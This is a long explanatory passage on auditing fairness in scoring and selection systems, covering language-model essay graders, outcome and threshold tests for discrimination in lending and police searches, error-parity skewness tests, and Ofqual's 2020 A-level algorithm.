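When testing companies check groups at all, they often check only the averages. According to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), the standardised mean difference is typically the only analysis they carry out or report for each group. An earlier paper, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018), also investigated notable gaps between average machine and human scores for certain demographic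 groups on the GRE.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the limit looser for groups with a wider spread. *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026) reports human scores for American school essays, marked from 1 to 6. In its test set, the standard deviation was 1.29 for Asian students and 0.97 for Black students. If a grader scored both groups 0.16 points too high, dividing by these standard deviations would give a standardised difference of 0.12 for the Asian students, which passes, and 0.16 for the Black students, which fails.

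### How a grader that squeezes marks can pass

Suppose a grader ranks every essay correctly but halves each score's distance from the average of 50. An essay that deserves 70 gets 60, and one that deserves 30 gets 40. The grader scores two groups, both with a mean of 50 but with standard deviations of 8 and 12, and students below 35 get extra help. For simplicity, assume the human marks contain no noise.

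| | Narrow group | Wide group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, human marks | 8 | 12 |
| Standard deviation, machine marks | 4 | 6 |
| Standardised mean difference | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Kappa | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Below 35 on human marks | 3.0% | 10.6% |
| Below 35 on machine marks | 0.01% | 0.6% |

The grader passes all three checks in both groups, but almost no students get help any more. In the wide group, 10 of every 100 students lose help, compared with 3 in the narrow group. The kappa stays above 0.70 even if the grader ranks students imperfectly and the correlation falls to 0.9.

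The mean difference detects squeezing in a group whose average is far from the overall average. If a group averages 45 on human marks with a standard deviation of 10, this grader would give it an average of 47.5, which is a standardised difference of 0.32. But the mean difference misses squeezing when the group averages are close together.

Real engines usually squeeze marks less severely. In Texas, the two human raters' combined marks for ideas in the grade 5 essay had a standard deviation of 1.99, compared with 1.85 for the engine's marks. The standardised mean difference was only −0.01. The standard deviation was also lower for the engine on the grade 6 essay, at 2.12 compared with 2.26, but in grade 7 the engine's marks were slightly more spread out than the humans'. So an auditor can't assume that every engine squeezes marks, or that one engine does so on every question.

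A somewhat smaller spread isn't necessarily a fault, either, because human marks contain noise that a good grader shouldn't reproduce. On the ETS question above, the machine scores had a standard deviation of 0.57, which is lower than the 0.63 of the human marks but matches the estimate for the true scores. An auditor should therefore compare the spread of a machine's scores with that of the true scores, separately for each group.

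Graders also squeeze marks because the scores that minimise squared error are closer to the average, especially when the grader is less accurate. A grader trained to minimise squared error behaves much like the selector who uses expected quality. If it learns less from one group's essays than from another's, it may give the first group fewer very high marks even when the groups are equally good.

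Casabianca and colleagues explore a stricter check that other ETS researchers had proposed, which measures how much of the variance in true scores the machine scores account for. On one question, they found a kappa of 0.86 and a standardised mean difference of 0.01, which both look excellent, but the stricter measure was only 0.25. A common repair for squeezing is to stretch the machine scores until their mean and standard deviation match those of the human marks. This works well for the imaginary grader above, whose ranking is perfect, but with a less accurate grader it magnifies the errors along with the real differences.

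### What studies of language-model graders have found

A language model can grade essays after training on marked examples or from written instructions alone. Several studies have found that such graders avoid the extremes of the scale. *MAGIC* (2025) compared the scores that Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, gave GRE essays with human scores. The model's scores stayed near the average, while the humans used the whole scale.

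In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained a larger Gemma model on 480 marked essays and used it to grade 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. ETS's human raters had put each essay in a low, medium or high band. The model put 42% of the low essays and 27% of the high ones in the medium band.

The errors differed by first language in a way that overall agreement would not reveal:

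| | German speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Essays in the high band, human raters | 61.2% | 17.1% |
| Model and human raters agree, all essays | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Agreement on medium-band essays | 63.6% | 91.9% |
| Agreement on high-band essays | 85.6% | 51.6% |

Agreement over all essays was slightly better for Japanese speakers than for German speakers. But the model moved 48% of the Japanese speakers' high-band essays down to the medium band, compared with 14% for German speakers. In every band, speakers of four European languages scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The mix of languages in the training essays didn't explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of training essays, yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

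Gayed offers two explanations. Three bands are coarse, so the German speakers' essays in the high band may really have been better than the Japanese speakers'. Or the model may react to features of language that have little to do with quality. His figures give some support to the first. The 11 languages fall in almost the same order whether ranked by their share of high-band essays or by how generously the model scored them within bands (rank correlation 0.96). Real differences within the bands would produce this pattern, and so would noise in the human ratings, since a high rating is more likely to be lucky in a group where few people get one. But statistical discrimination would produce it too, if the model uses signs of a writer's first language as evidence of quality. Finer human marks, from several raters per essay, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

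Race and sex have shown smaller differences in some studies. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) compared eight models and found similar errors for Asian and non-Asian writers and for older and younger ones. The exceptions were one model, and gaps of up to 5% on two types of writing. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that first language affected scoring errors in five of its essay sets and sex in only one. Badola and colleagues trained a small language model on essays by students of different races. Its kappa was 0.84 for White students and 0.81 for every other group. The standardised mean difference ranged from 0.146 for White students to 0.178 for a mixed category of others, so some groups were just inside the 0.15 limit and some just outside.

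Writing style can be a proxy for group membership that the data doesn't record. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two models gave essays lower scores for informal or non-native phrasing. Phrasing made little difference in mathematics, but that was because the models gave nearly full marks to most answers. Their mathematics scores therefore had almost no spread and almost no correlation with the human scores.

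Other studies don't break results down by group, but they show that a model can be accurate on average and still misjudge individual essays. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested several open models without special training. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, scored American school essays on average only 0.05 points below human raters on a six-point scale, but its kappa was 0.60, below the industry's 0.70 threshold. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), the models' average bias was also small, but the typical error on an individual essay was between 2.7 and 5.0 points out of 27.

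Auditors can check for this kind of error by group. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) uses a measure that squares each essay's error and then calculates how much of the variation in squared errors the students' demographic attributes explain. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. If a grader is 3 points too generous to half a group and 3 points too harsh to the other half, the average error is 0 but the average squared error is 9. (A few very large errors can dominate this figure.)

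### One student, several runs

The spread of scores across a group is different from the variation in one student's score when the grader runs again. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so they can give the same essay different marks on different runs. Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples. If a developer retrains a model on the same data, its average accuracy may barely change even though many individual marks do.

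To measure scoring noise, an auditor needs scores from several runs for each student. The standard deviation of one student's scores shows how much that student's mark depends on the run, and averaging the variances within each group lets the auditor compare groups. Run-to-run variation matters most near a cutoff. A student whose scores average 2 marks below the pass mark, with a standard deviation of 3 between runs, would pass about a quarter of the time. If run-to-run variation is larger in one group, more of its members near the cutoff pass or fail by chance, even if both groups have the same average and overall spread.

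Consistency from run to run doesn't make a score accurate. Gayed set his model to give an essay the same score on every run, yet it disagreed with the human raters' band for 22% of essays. He also describes an earlier study of GPT-3 in which repeated runs agreed much better with each other (a kappa of 0.68) than with human ratings (0.39). *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that averaging repeated scores makes them more stable but no more accurate. An auditor who estimated reliability from reruns alone would overstate how well the grader measures writing.

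Upgrading a model can shift scores more than rerunning it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, one upgrade within the same family of models moved essay scores by as much as 13% of the scale. Two equally good essays could therefore get quite different marks if one was submitted before the upgrade and the other after. The study recommends regularly rescoring a fixed set of essays, and a set of 20 was enough to detect four of the five shifts. A larger set, with enough essays from each group, could also show whether an upgrade affects some students more than others.

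Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, provide some evidence that instability differs by group, although they studied rewording instead of retraining. They asked language models the same questions in the styles of different demographic groups and found that the answers varied more within some groups than others. Taking a majority vote over several answers reduced the disparities, as did rewriting the questions in neutral language. They studied answer quality in general, so the size of the effect may not carry over to grading. But a grader also has to respond to differences in phrasing, and it can't rewrite an essay in neutral language if it has to mark the writing.

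## Average success rates among people already selected

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan, and an employer learns how well someone does the job only if it hires them. Auditors therefore often have outcomes only for the people who were selected. The **outcome test** compares how often the selected members of each group succeed, and treats a higher success rate as a sign that the group faced a stricter standard. For example, if approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender may have approved only exceptionally safe women.

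The economist Gary Becker proposed the test to avoid a weakness in comparing selection rates. A group may have a low approval rate because the lender is biased or because its applicants are riskier, and the auditor rarely has all the information the lender had. Becker argued that a lender with one standard would turn down risky applicants from both groups, so the people it approved from each group should repay equally often, even if one group was riskier overall. Researchers have since applied the test to hiring, publishing and especially policing. Software auditors call the success rate among selected people precision or positive predictive value, and they call equal rates across groups predictive parity.

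### What the test assumes

The test assumes that the decision-maker estimates each person's chance of success and selects everyone whose chance reaches a cutoff. Discrimination means setting a higher cutoff for one group than another. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* defines racial bias as a departure from accurate statistical discrimination, so a lender who used race to make accurate predictions would pass the test.

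Success must also mean the same thing in every group. If managers rate one group's work too harshly, that group's success rate will look low even if the employer hired only the group's best applicants. A lender that cares about profit may also have good reason to use different cutoffs for large and small loans, and an auditor who counts only repayments could mistake this for bias.

People's reactions to the rule can also complicate comparisons of success rates. Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021) consider settings where people choose the attribute they are judged on, such as whether to carry drugs in a car, and the decision-maker sets the rule with those choices in mind. The best rule then produces different success rates at the cutoff in different groups, even if the decision-maker has no wish to discriminate.

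Most of the dispute, though, is about using averages. A cutoff determines the chance of repaying for the **marginal** applicant, the last one the lender would approve. If a lender requires everybody to have at least a 50% chance of repaying, its marginal applicants repay half the time in every group. But records rarely show who was marginal, so auditors average over everyone approved, including people far above the cutoff. Economists call the resulting problem **infra-marginality**.

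### One standard, two repayment rates

Suppose half of Red applicants have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and half have a 10% chance. Half of Blue applicants have a 60% chance and half have a 40% chance. The average chance is 50% in both groups, but Red's chances are more spread out. A lender approves everyone above 50%, whatever their group. Approved Red applicants repay 90% of the time and approved Blue applicants 60% of the time, so an auditor using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the lender was stricter with Red.

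Now suppose the lower Red chance is 30% instead of 10%, and a second lender approves Red applicants with at least a 20% chance of repaying and Blue applicants with at least a 50% chance. It approves every Red applicant, and approved applicants in both groups repay 60% of the time on average. The outcome test shows no difference, although this lender turns away Blue applicants with a 40% chance of repaying and lends to Red applicants with a 30% chance.

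Both errors follow from the same sum:

success rate = cutoff + average margin by which selected people exceed it

| | Approved | Cutoff | Average margin | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender, Red | 50% | 50% | 40 points | 90% |
| First lender, Blue | 50% | 50% | 10 points | 60% |
| Second lender, Red | 100% | 20% | 40 points | 60% |
| Second lender, Blue | 50% | 50% | 10 points | 60% |

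An auditor sees only the approval and repayment rates, and can't tell how much of a repayment rate is due to the lender's cutoff and how much is due to how far approved borrowers are above it.

Success rates among selected people can also differ because one group's chances are higher on average, even when both groups' chances are about equally spread out. *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) illustrates this with two groups of loan applicants. With a single cutoff of a 50% chance of repayment, borrowers repay 71% of the time in the safer group and 64% in the other.

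Differences in noise can have the same effect. In the earlier example of an employer who selects everyone with an expected quality of at least 65, the people selected have an average true quality of 68.7 in the low-noise group and 66.7 in the high-noise group. Under an outcome test, the employer would appear to have demanded more of the low-noise group, when it was actually better at identifying that group's best candidates.

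Using one cutoff doesn't make a lender fair, either. Blue applicants may all look middling because the lender knows little about them. Better data might show that, as with Red applicants, some have a 90% chance of repaying and others a 10% chance. Gaebler and Goel give the example of redlining, in which American lenders ignored evidence of individual creditworthiness to justify refusing loans to racial minorities.

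### Police searches in North Carolina

Because a police search is a burden, a lower success rate is the sign of possible discrimination. If searches of Black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of White drivers, the outcome test suggests that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) examined how far such results can mislead. They obtained records of 9.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014 and analysed the 4.5 million made by the 100 largest local police departments.

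They first show that search rates and hit rates (the share of searches that find contraband) can't by themselves establish whether police discriminate. In an invented example, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and the hit rates are 39% and 44%. If the two groups' risks of carrying contraband are about equally spread out, these figures could result from officers searching red drivers whose risk is above 30% and blue drivers whose risk is above 35%, which would discriminate against red drivers. But if blue drivers' risks are more spread out, the same figures could result from thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would discriminate against blue drivers.

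Their **threshold test** therefore estimates the thresholds and the distributions of risk together. Each racial group in each department has three unknowns: the search threshold, the average risk and how widely the risks vary. The data include only two figures for each, the search rate and the hit rate. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 figures.

Simoiu and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that risks follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. They build each distribution from one component for the driver's race and another for the department, which leaves 606 unknowns. They then look for values that would produce the observed rates, pulling estimates for departments with few stops towards the state average.

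| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

The hit rates for Black and White drivers differ by only three points, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers is half that for White drivers. In 42 departments, search rates and hit rates conflicted on which of these two groups officers treated worse. The threshold test was far more consistent, estimating lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers than for White drivers in nearly every department. Asian drivers' low hit rate suggests discrimination, but their threshold is close to the one for White drivers.

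Raleigh shows how hit rates can suggest bias against the wrong group. Police there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of White drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. Taken alone, the hit rates suggest bias against White drivers. But the threshold test estimates that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was above 6%, and White drivers when it was above 9%. It also estimates that far more Black drivers were in the high-risk tail. One possible reason is that Black drivers more often had contraband in plain view. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches succeed about half the time.

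The statewide result held up in several checks. Black and Hispanic drivers still faced lower thresholds than White drivers when Simoiu and colleagues split the data by year, time of day, age or sex. When they counted only searches that required probable cause, the estimated thresholds rose to 40% for White drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. When they replaced race with the day of the week, the test correctly showed little difference.

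But the records don't show what crime an officer suspected. If officers search on weaker evidence when they suspect a more serious offence, and suspect such offences more often among Black drivers, the thresholds could differ without discrimination. The same could happen if officers search more readily in heavily policed neighbourhoods. Gaebler and Goel also acknowledge that the threshold test, which Goel helped to invent, is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine its estimates.

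Researchers have nevertheless used the test widely. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) introduced a version that runs more than 100 times faster, and *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) applied the method to stops across the United States.

### Combining selection rates with success rates

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler alternative that needs only each group's selection rate and success rate. Their **robust outcome test** indicates discrimination against a group if a lender approves its members less often than other applicants and those it approves repay more often. For police searches, the signs are a higher search rate and a lower hit rate. Any other combination is inconclusive.

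The test is rightly inconclusive about the first lender above, whose approval rates are equal. It is also inconclusive about the second, whose repayment rates are equal, so it misses a real double standard. In North Carolina as a whole, the test finds discrimination against Black and Hispanic drivers and is inconclusive about Asian drivers.

Gaebler and Goel prove that a finding of discrimination is correct if the groups satisfy the **monotone likelihood ratio condition**. This condition holds if the share of Blue applicants among those equally likely to repay either never falls or never rises as the likelihood of repayment increases.

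Under this condition, one group is safer than the other, meaning that at any shared cutoff, at least as large a share of its members qualify, and those who qualify repay at least as often on average. Suppose Blue's cutoff is no higher than Red's. If Blue is the safer group, the lender approves at least as large a share of Blue applicants as of Red ones. If Red is the safer group, approved Blue applicants repay no more often than approved Red ones, because a lower cutoff can't raise Blue's repayment rate. So an auditor who finds that Blue has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate can conclude that Blue faced a higher cutoff.

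Unequal spread can break the condition. Gaebler and Goel note that two normal distributions satisfy it only if their standard deviations are equal. Chances of repayment lie between 0 and 1, so they can't be exactly normal. Beta distributions can satisfy the condition with somewhat different spreads, as long as the two curves cross only once.

A small change to the first lender's applicants makes the test give the wrong result. Suppose 40% of Red applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and 60% have a 10% chance. With a single cutoff of 50%, the lender approves 40% of Red applicants and 50% of Blue ones, and the repayment rates among those approved are still 90% and 60%. Red has a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate, so the test wrongly indicates discrimination. The condition fails because Red applicants have either the highest or the lowest chances of repaying, with Blue applicants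 in between.

Gaebler and Goel looked for such patterns in data on online loans, reoffending by defendants in Florida, police stops of pedestrians in New York and law students' bar exam results. They estimated each person's risk with a statistical model and compared the racial mix at different levels of risk. The condition held approximately in all four datasets but not exactly in any. They then simulated decisions with many pairs of cutoffs. When the robust test was conclusive, it nearly always identified the right group, while the simple outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-maker favoured.

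This is encouraging, but the models lacked some of the information real decision-makers had. For instance, a police officer sees how a pedestrian behaves, and this might separate high risks from low ones better in one group than in another. The real distributions could then violate the condition more severely than the estimated ones.

The largest application covers 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. The robust test indicates discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and is inconclusive in nearly all the other cases. The simple test suggests that about a third of the agencies searched White people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel consider this implausible given earlier research, though Goel co-wrote several of the studies they cite. They couldn't check the condition directly in California because the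 records lack the details needed to estimate risk.

The robust test is less useful when the groups' average risks are far apart, because the safer group then tends to have higher approval and repayment rates even if the lender is moderately biased against one of the groups. In the simulations, this happened most with the bar exam data. The test also doesn't measure how large a double standard is.

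### When the simple test works

Supporters of simple outcome tests can reply that infra-marginality matters only if average and marginal success rates differ much. Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, found little difference between the two rates among Texas highway troopers. They compared troopers who search often with troopers who rarely do, using speeding stops, where chance largely determines which trooper a driver meets at a given place and time.

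Troopers who searched twice as often found contraband about twice as often, so their hit rates were about the same. If troopers searched the most suspicious drivers first, those who searched more people should have had lower hit rates. The extra searches were about as successful as the rest, so the average hit rate is a good guide to the marginal one. Compared with searches of White drivers at similar places and times, searches of Black drivers were about 15% less likely to succeed and searches of Hispanic drivers about 30% less likely.

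In an older, theoretical defence, the economists Knowles, Persico and Todd argued in 2001 that if one group carried contraband more often, unbiased police would search it more, and its members would carry less until hit rates were equal across groups. Critics object that drivers don't know their chances of being searched. Feigenberg and Miller found little sign that drivers responded this way when Texas sent many more troopers to the border in 2014. Searches rose sharply, but the hit rate barely changed.

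The Texas result probably doesn't extend to lending. Average and marginal hit rates matched there because troopers could hardly tell which of the drivers they might search were more likely to carry contraband. Lenders are better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. When one borrower defaulted and another repaid, Gaebler and Goel's model of online loans rates the defaulter as riskier 73% of the time. Many approved borrowers will therefore be much safer than those at the cutoff.

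Feigenberg and Miller also show that equal marginal hit rates don't justify unequal search rates. The extra searches were about as likely to turn up contraband for Black drivers as for White ones, so a test based on marginal searches would find no bias against Black drivers. Yet troopers searched Black drivers about 2.6 times as often as White ones at similar places and times. They could have found more contraband with the same total number of searches by searching all racial groups at the same rate.

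### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor who has only success rates can't tell which group faced the stricter standard, unless there is evidence like that from Texas that average and marginal rates are close. If a group has both a lower selection rate and a higher success rate, that is good evidence of a double standard, provided that the groups' chances of success have similar spreads and both differences are too large for chance to explain. An inconclusive result doesn't show that the decision-maker was fair. In Raleigh, for example, the robust test would be inconclusive about Black drivers, while the threshold test suggests discrimination.

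With a risk estimate for every applicant, including those the lender rejected, an auditor can compare approval rates among people with similar chances of repaying. This would expose the second lender, which approved Red applicants with a 30% chance of repaying but rejected Blue applicants with a 40% chance. The auditor can also plot each group's risks to check whether the robust test's condition holds.

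If software makes the decisions, the auditor may be able to look up the cutoff, but still has to check that a score means the same thing in each group. Suppose the software underestimates Blue applicants' chances of repayment by 10 percentage points. Blue applicants then need a true chance of 60% to meet a 50% cutoff. Gaebler and Goel count this as a double standard even if the lender didn't intend it. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proposes a measure of how far a system departs from a single cutoff on true chances, and proves that more accurate systems depart less, within a margin of error.

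Risk estimates can mislead too. Repayment records cover only people who got loans, so a model trained on them may misjudge the kinds of applicant the lender usually rejected. Auditors can also adjust for too much. Suppose police search on weaker evidence in neighbourhoods with many residents from racial minorities, but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike. An auditor who compares people only within neighbourhoods will find no discrimination, even though minorities face a lower search threshold across the city as a whole.

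## Skew: when a few people carry most of the error

Suppose a grader marks two groups of ten students. In the first group, it gives nine students 1 mark too many and one student 9 marks too few. In the second, it gives five students 3 marks too many and five students 3 marks too few. Both groups have a mean error of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, but the skewness is about −2.67 in the first group and 0 in the second.

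Which group fares worse depends on how many marks a student can afford to lose:

| A student misses a university place by losing | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 marks or more | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 marks or more | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The first group has the largest individual loss, but the second may have more people who lose out. Auditors may disagree about which is worse, and they can't see this difference from the mean and standard deviation alone.

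A far larger loss is also possible with the same mean and standard deviation. In a group of 100, the grader could give one student about 30 marks too few and everyone else 0.3 marks too many. The mean error would still be 0 and the standard deviation 3, but the skewness would be about −9.8.

Skewness doesn't measure the size of a loss, though. If the grader gave nine students 0.1 marks too many and the tenth 0.9 too few, the skewness would again be −2.67, the lowest possible value for ten students, although nobody would lose a full mark. An auditor who reports skewness should also report the largest losses in marks.

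### Error parity

*Error Parity Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes a test for systems that predict numbers, based on the standard that errors should have the same distribution in every group. The paper usually defines an error as the prediction minus the true value, so a positive error means the prediction was too high. If the true values vary widely, an auditor can use percentage errors instead.

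The test has two stages. The auditor first compares the whole distributions with the Anderson–Darling test. Gursoy and Kakadiaris prefer it to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test because it is more sensitive to differences in the tails. If the result isn't statistically significant, the auditor counts the system as fair. If it is, the auditor compares the groups' means, variances, skewness and kurtosis. **Kurtosis** is calculated like skewness but with fourth powers instead of cubes, so it is high when a few errors are extreme in either direction.

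This second stage uses a **permutation test**, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. Only 12 of the 184,756 ways to divide the twenty students above into two groups of ten give a difference in skewness of 2.67 or more, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris explain how to read each difference with the example of a system that sets credit card limits for men and women:

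| If men's errors have | and the other figures are equal, then |
|---|---|
| A higher mean | men get more generous limits on average |
| A higher variance | men's limits are less consistent |
| Positive skewness, and women's have negative | a few men get far too much and a few women far too little |
| Higher kurtosis | more men get limits that are extremely high, extremely low or both |

They add that skewed errors or high kurtosis may mean that the model has not learned well for that group.

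When groups are small, it is risky to count a system as fair whenever the first test finds no difference. Gursoy and Kakadiaris say that their method works well even on small samples, because ten people are enough for a significant result at the 1% level. With five people in each group, there are 252 possible splits, and the two most extreme make up 0.8% of them. Only these two can count as significant, so an auditor with ten people would miss almost any other difference.

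### Does one person's gain cause another's loss?

Gursoy and Kakadiaris say that some men benefit "at the cost of" other men when the groups' mean errors are equal but men's errors vary more. They make a similar claim about skewness. The arithmetic is sound, because if a group's mean error is 0, the marks some members gain must equal the marks others lose.

The gains need not have caused the losses. If the grader corrected the mark of the student who lost 9, the other nine would keep their extra marks, and the group's mean error would rise to 0.9. Likewise, a bank can raise one man's credit limit without lowering another's.

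When the system shares out a fixed amount of something, one person can gain only if another loses, but the two may be in different groups. If ten university places go to the ten highest marks among the twenty students, a student who gets in because of an extra mark displaces whoever comes eleventh, who could be from either group.

Positive errors can also do harm. A credit limit that is too high can lead a customer into debt, and a student whose predicted mark is too high may miss out on extra help. An auditor has to establish which kind of error does the harm before interpreting the sign of the skewness.

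### The test on COVID-19 forecasts

Gursoy and Kakadiaris tried their method on forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases in US counties in 2021. They labelled 2,494 counties as White because their share of non-Hispanic White residents was above the national figure, and compared them with the other 648. They tested four models and an ensemble that combined forecasts, and left out any week in which a county had fewer than 100 new cases.

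The error distributions differed significantly for all five. The ensemble's forecasts were on average 10% too low in White counties and 6% too low in the others. The standard deviations were 33% and 36%, a difference that Gursoy and Kakadiaris concede may not matter in practice. The relative difference was larger in the tails. The ensemble forecast more than double the actual number of cases 0.4% of the time in White counties and 1% elsewhere.

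Skewness differed significantly between the groups only for the ensemble, and kurtosis did not differ significantly for any of the five models. One model's kurtosis was 940 in White counties and 1,550 in the others, but this difference could have been due to chance. A few extreme errors can determine a group's kurtosis, so it changes a lot when the test shuffles those errors between groups.

These results demonstrate the method but are not strong evidence of unfairness. Gursoy and Kakadiaris acknowledge this, noting that the case counts were unreliable and the labelling of counties debatable. They also appear to treat each weekly forecast as a separate observation, although a county's errors in successive weeks are probably related, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. It is also unclear who was worse off, because a forecast that is too low could bring a county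 fewer medical resources but also lighter restrictions.

### How floors and ceilings create skew

The COVID-19 percentage errors also couldn't fall below −100%, because a forecast can't be below zero cases, but they had no upper limit. This probably helps explain why skewness was positive for every model in both sets of counties. Many of the ensemble's errors in White counties were close to −100%, and Gursoy and Kakadiaris think these forecasts of zero account for much of the lower average there.

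Marking scales have a floor and a ceiling. Suppose a grader's errors are equally likely to be −8, −4, 0, +4 or +8 marks, but no mark can exceed 100.

| | Students who deserve 60 | Students who deserve 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible errors | −8, −4, 0, +4, +8 | −8, −4, 0, +2, +2 |
| Mean error | 0 | −1.6 |
| Standard deviation | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Skewness | 0 | −0.6 |

For students who deserve 2 marks, the floor at 0 does the reverse, giving a mean error of +1.6 and a skewness of +0.6. A group with many top students will therefore seem to be marked harshly, with a tail of losses, even if the grader treats everyone alike. An auditor can check for this by comparing students who deserve similar marks and counting how many are at the limits of the scale.

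The ceiling explains the skew, but the losses can still do harm. A student who deserves 98 out of 100 can lose 8 marks through bad luck but gain only 2 through good luck.

### How rescaling changes averages and skew

Letter grades have no natural numerical values, so anyone averaging them has to choose some. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, counts a fail (U) as 0, an E as 1, a D as 2 and so on up to 6 for an A*. Suppose a third of one group get a D, a third get an E and a third fail, while everyone in another group gets an E. Both groups average 1, and the first group's skewness is 0.

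Another auditor might think the step from a fail to an E matters twice as much as the step from an E to a D, and so count a fail as 0, an E as 2 and a D as 3. No student's grade or rank changes, but the averages are no longer equal: the first group's is now 1.67 and the second's is 2. The first group's skewness is now −0.38.

Only uneven rescaling of this kind affects skewness. Converting marks out of 50 to percentages doubles a gap in means but doesn't change the skewness. Neither kind of rescaling changes the share of each group at or above a given grade, so an auditor should report those shares as well as the averages.

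### England's 2020 A-level algorithm

A levels are the exams that most English university applicants take at 18. When the pandemic forced the government to cancel them in 2020, teachers instead submitted a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students. The teachers' grades were generous, and would have put 37.7% of results at A or A*, compared with 25.2% in 2019.

Ofqual therefore had the exam boards standardise the grades with an algorithm. *Written submission from Roger Taylor, Chair of Ofqual* defended standardisation to Parliament, arguing that teachers vary considerably in how generously they grade and that relying on them alone might worsen socio-economic disadvantage.

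Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), explains the method with an example. The algorithm starts from a school's recent results in a subject and adjusts them if this year's students did better or worse in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, than their predecessors:

predicted share = past share + match rate × (forecast for this year's students − forecast for past students)

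The forecasts are based on how students with similar GCSE results have done nationally. The match rate reduces the adjustment when some students' GCSE results are missing. In the example, 42.7% of past students got a B or above, the forecasts are 43.7% and 38.3%, and the match rate is 0.89. The predicted share is 42.7% + 0.89 × (43.7% − 38.3%), or 47.5%.

The algorithm then assigns grades in the teachers' rank order. Of the 35 students in the example, the top three provisionally get an A*, the next five an A, and so on down to the last student, who fails. The exam boards finally adjusted the grade boundaries to bring national results into line with predictions.

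In a class of this size, the algorithm used the teachers' ranking of the students but not the grades they proposed. Even if the teachers had thought that all 35 students deserved to pass, the algorithm would still have provisionally failed the lowest-ranked student, because some of the school's past students had failed. If the teachers had moved that student up a place, another student would have received the fail instead.

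The method was riskiest for students who were unlike their school's previous students. If nobody at a school had recently got an A* in a subject, the predicted share of A*s would be close to zero unless the new students had better GCSE results as a group. One brilliant student would barely change that prediction.

### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

Results from a few past students are a poor guide to how the next few will do, so Ofqual treated small classes differently. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the numbers of current and past students in the data, which is always less than twice the smaller number. When this mean was below 5, students got the grades their teachers had given them. When it was above 15, the algorithm set the distribution of grades. In between, the exam boards combined the two. With 8 current students and 24 past ones, for example, the harmonic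 mean is 12, and the teachers' grades had a weight of 30%.

Teachers graded generously, so students in small classes did better. Of the schools and colleges that taught Latin, 72% had small classes in it, and the share of Latin students with an A or A* was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In psychology, the figures were 8% and 0.5 points. Ofqual decided not to offset this generosity by grading larger classes more harshly, because that would have pushed the larger classes' results below the national standard.

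The effects also varied by type of school:

| Share of results at A or A* | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensives | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academies | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state schools | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Small classes are the most likely reason for the independent schools' large gain. Ofqual's interim report notes that changes differ by type of school every year, but in 2019 these five types all had similar falls, of between 1.1 and 1.9 points.

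### What the comparison of group averages showed

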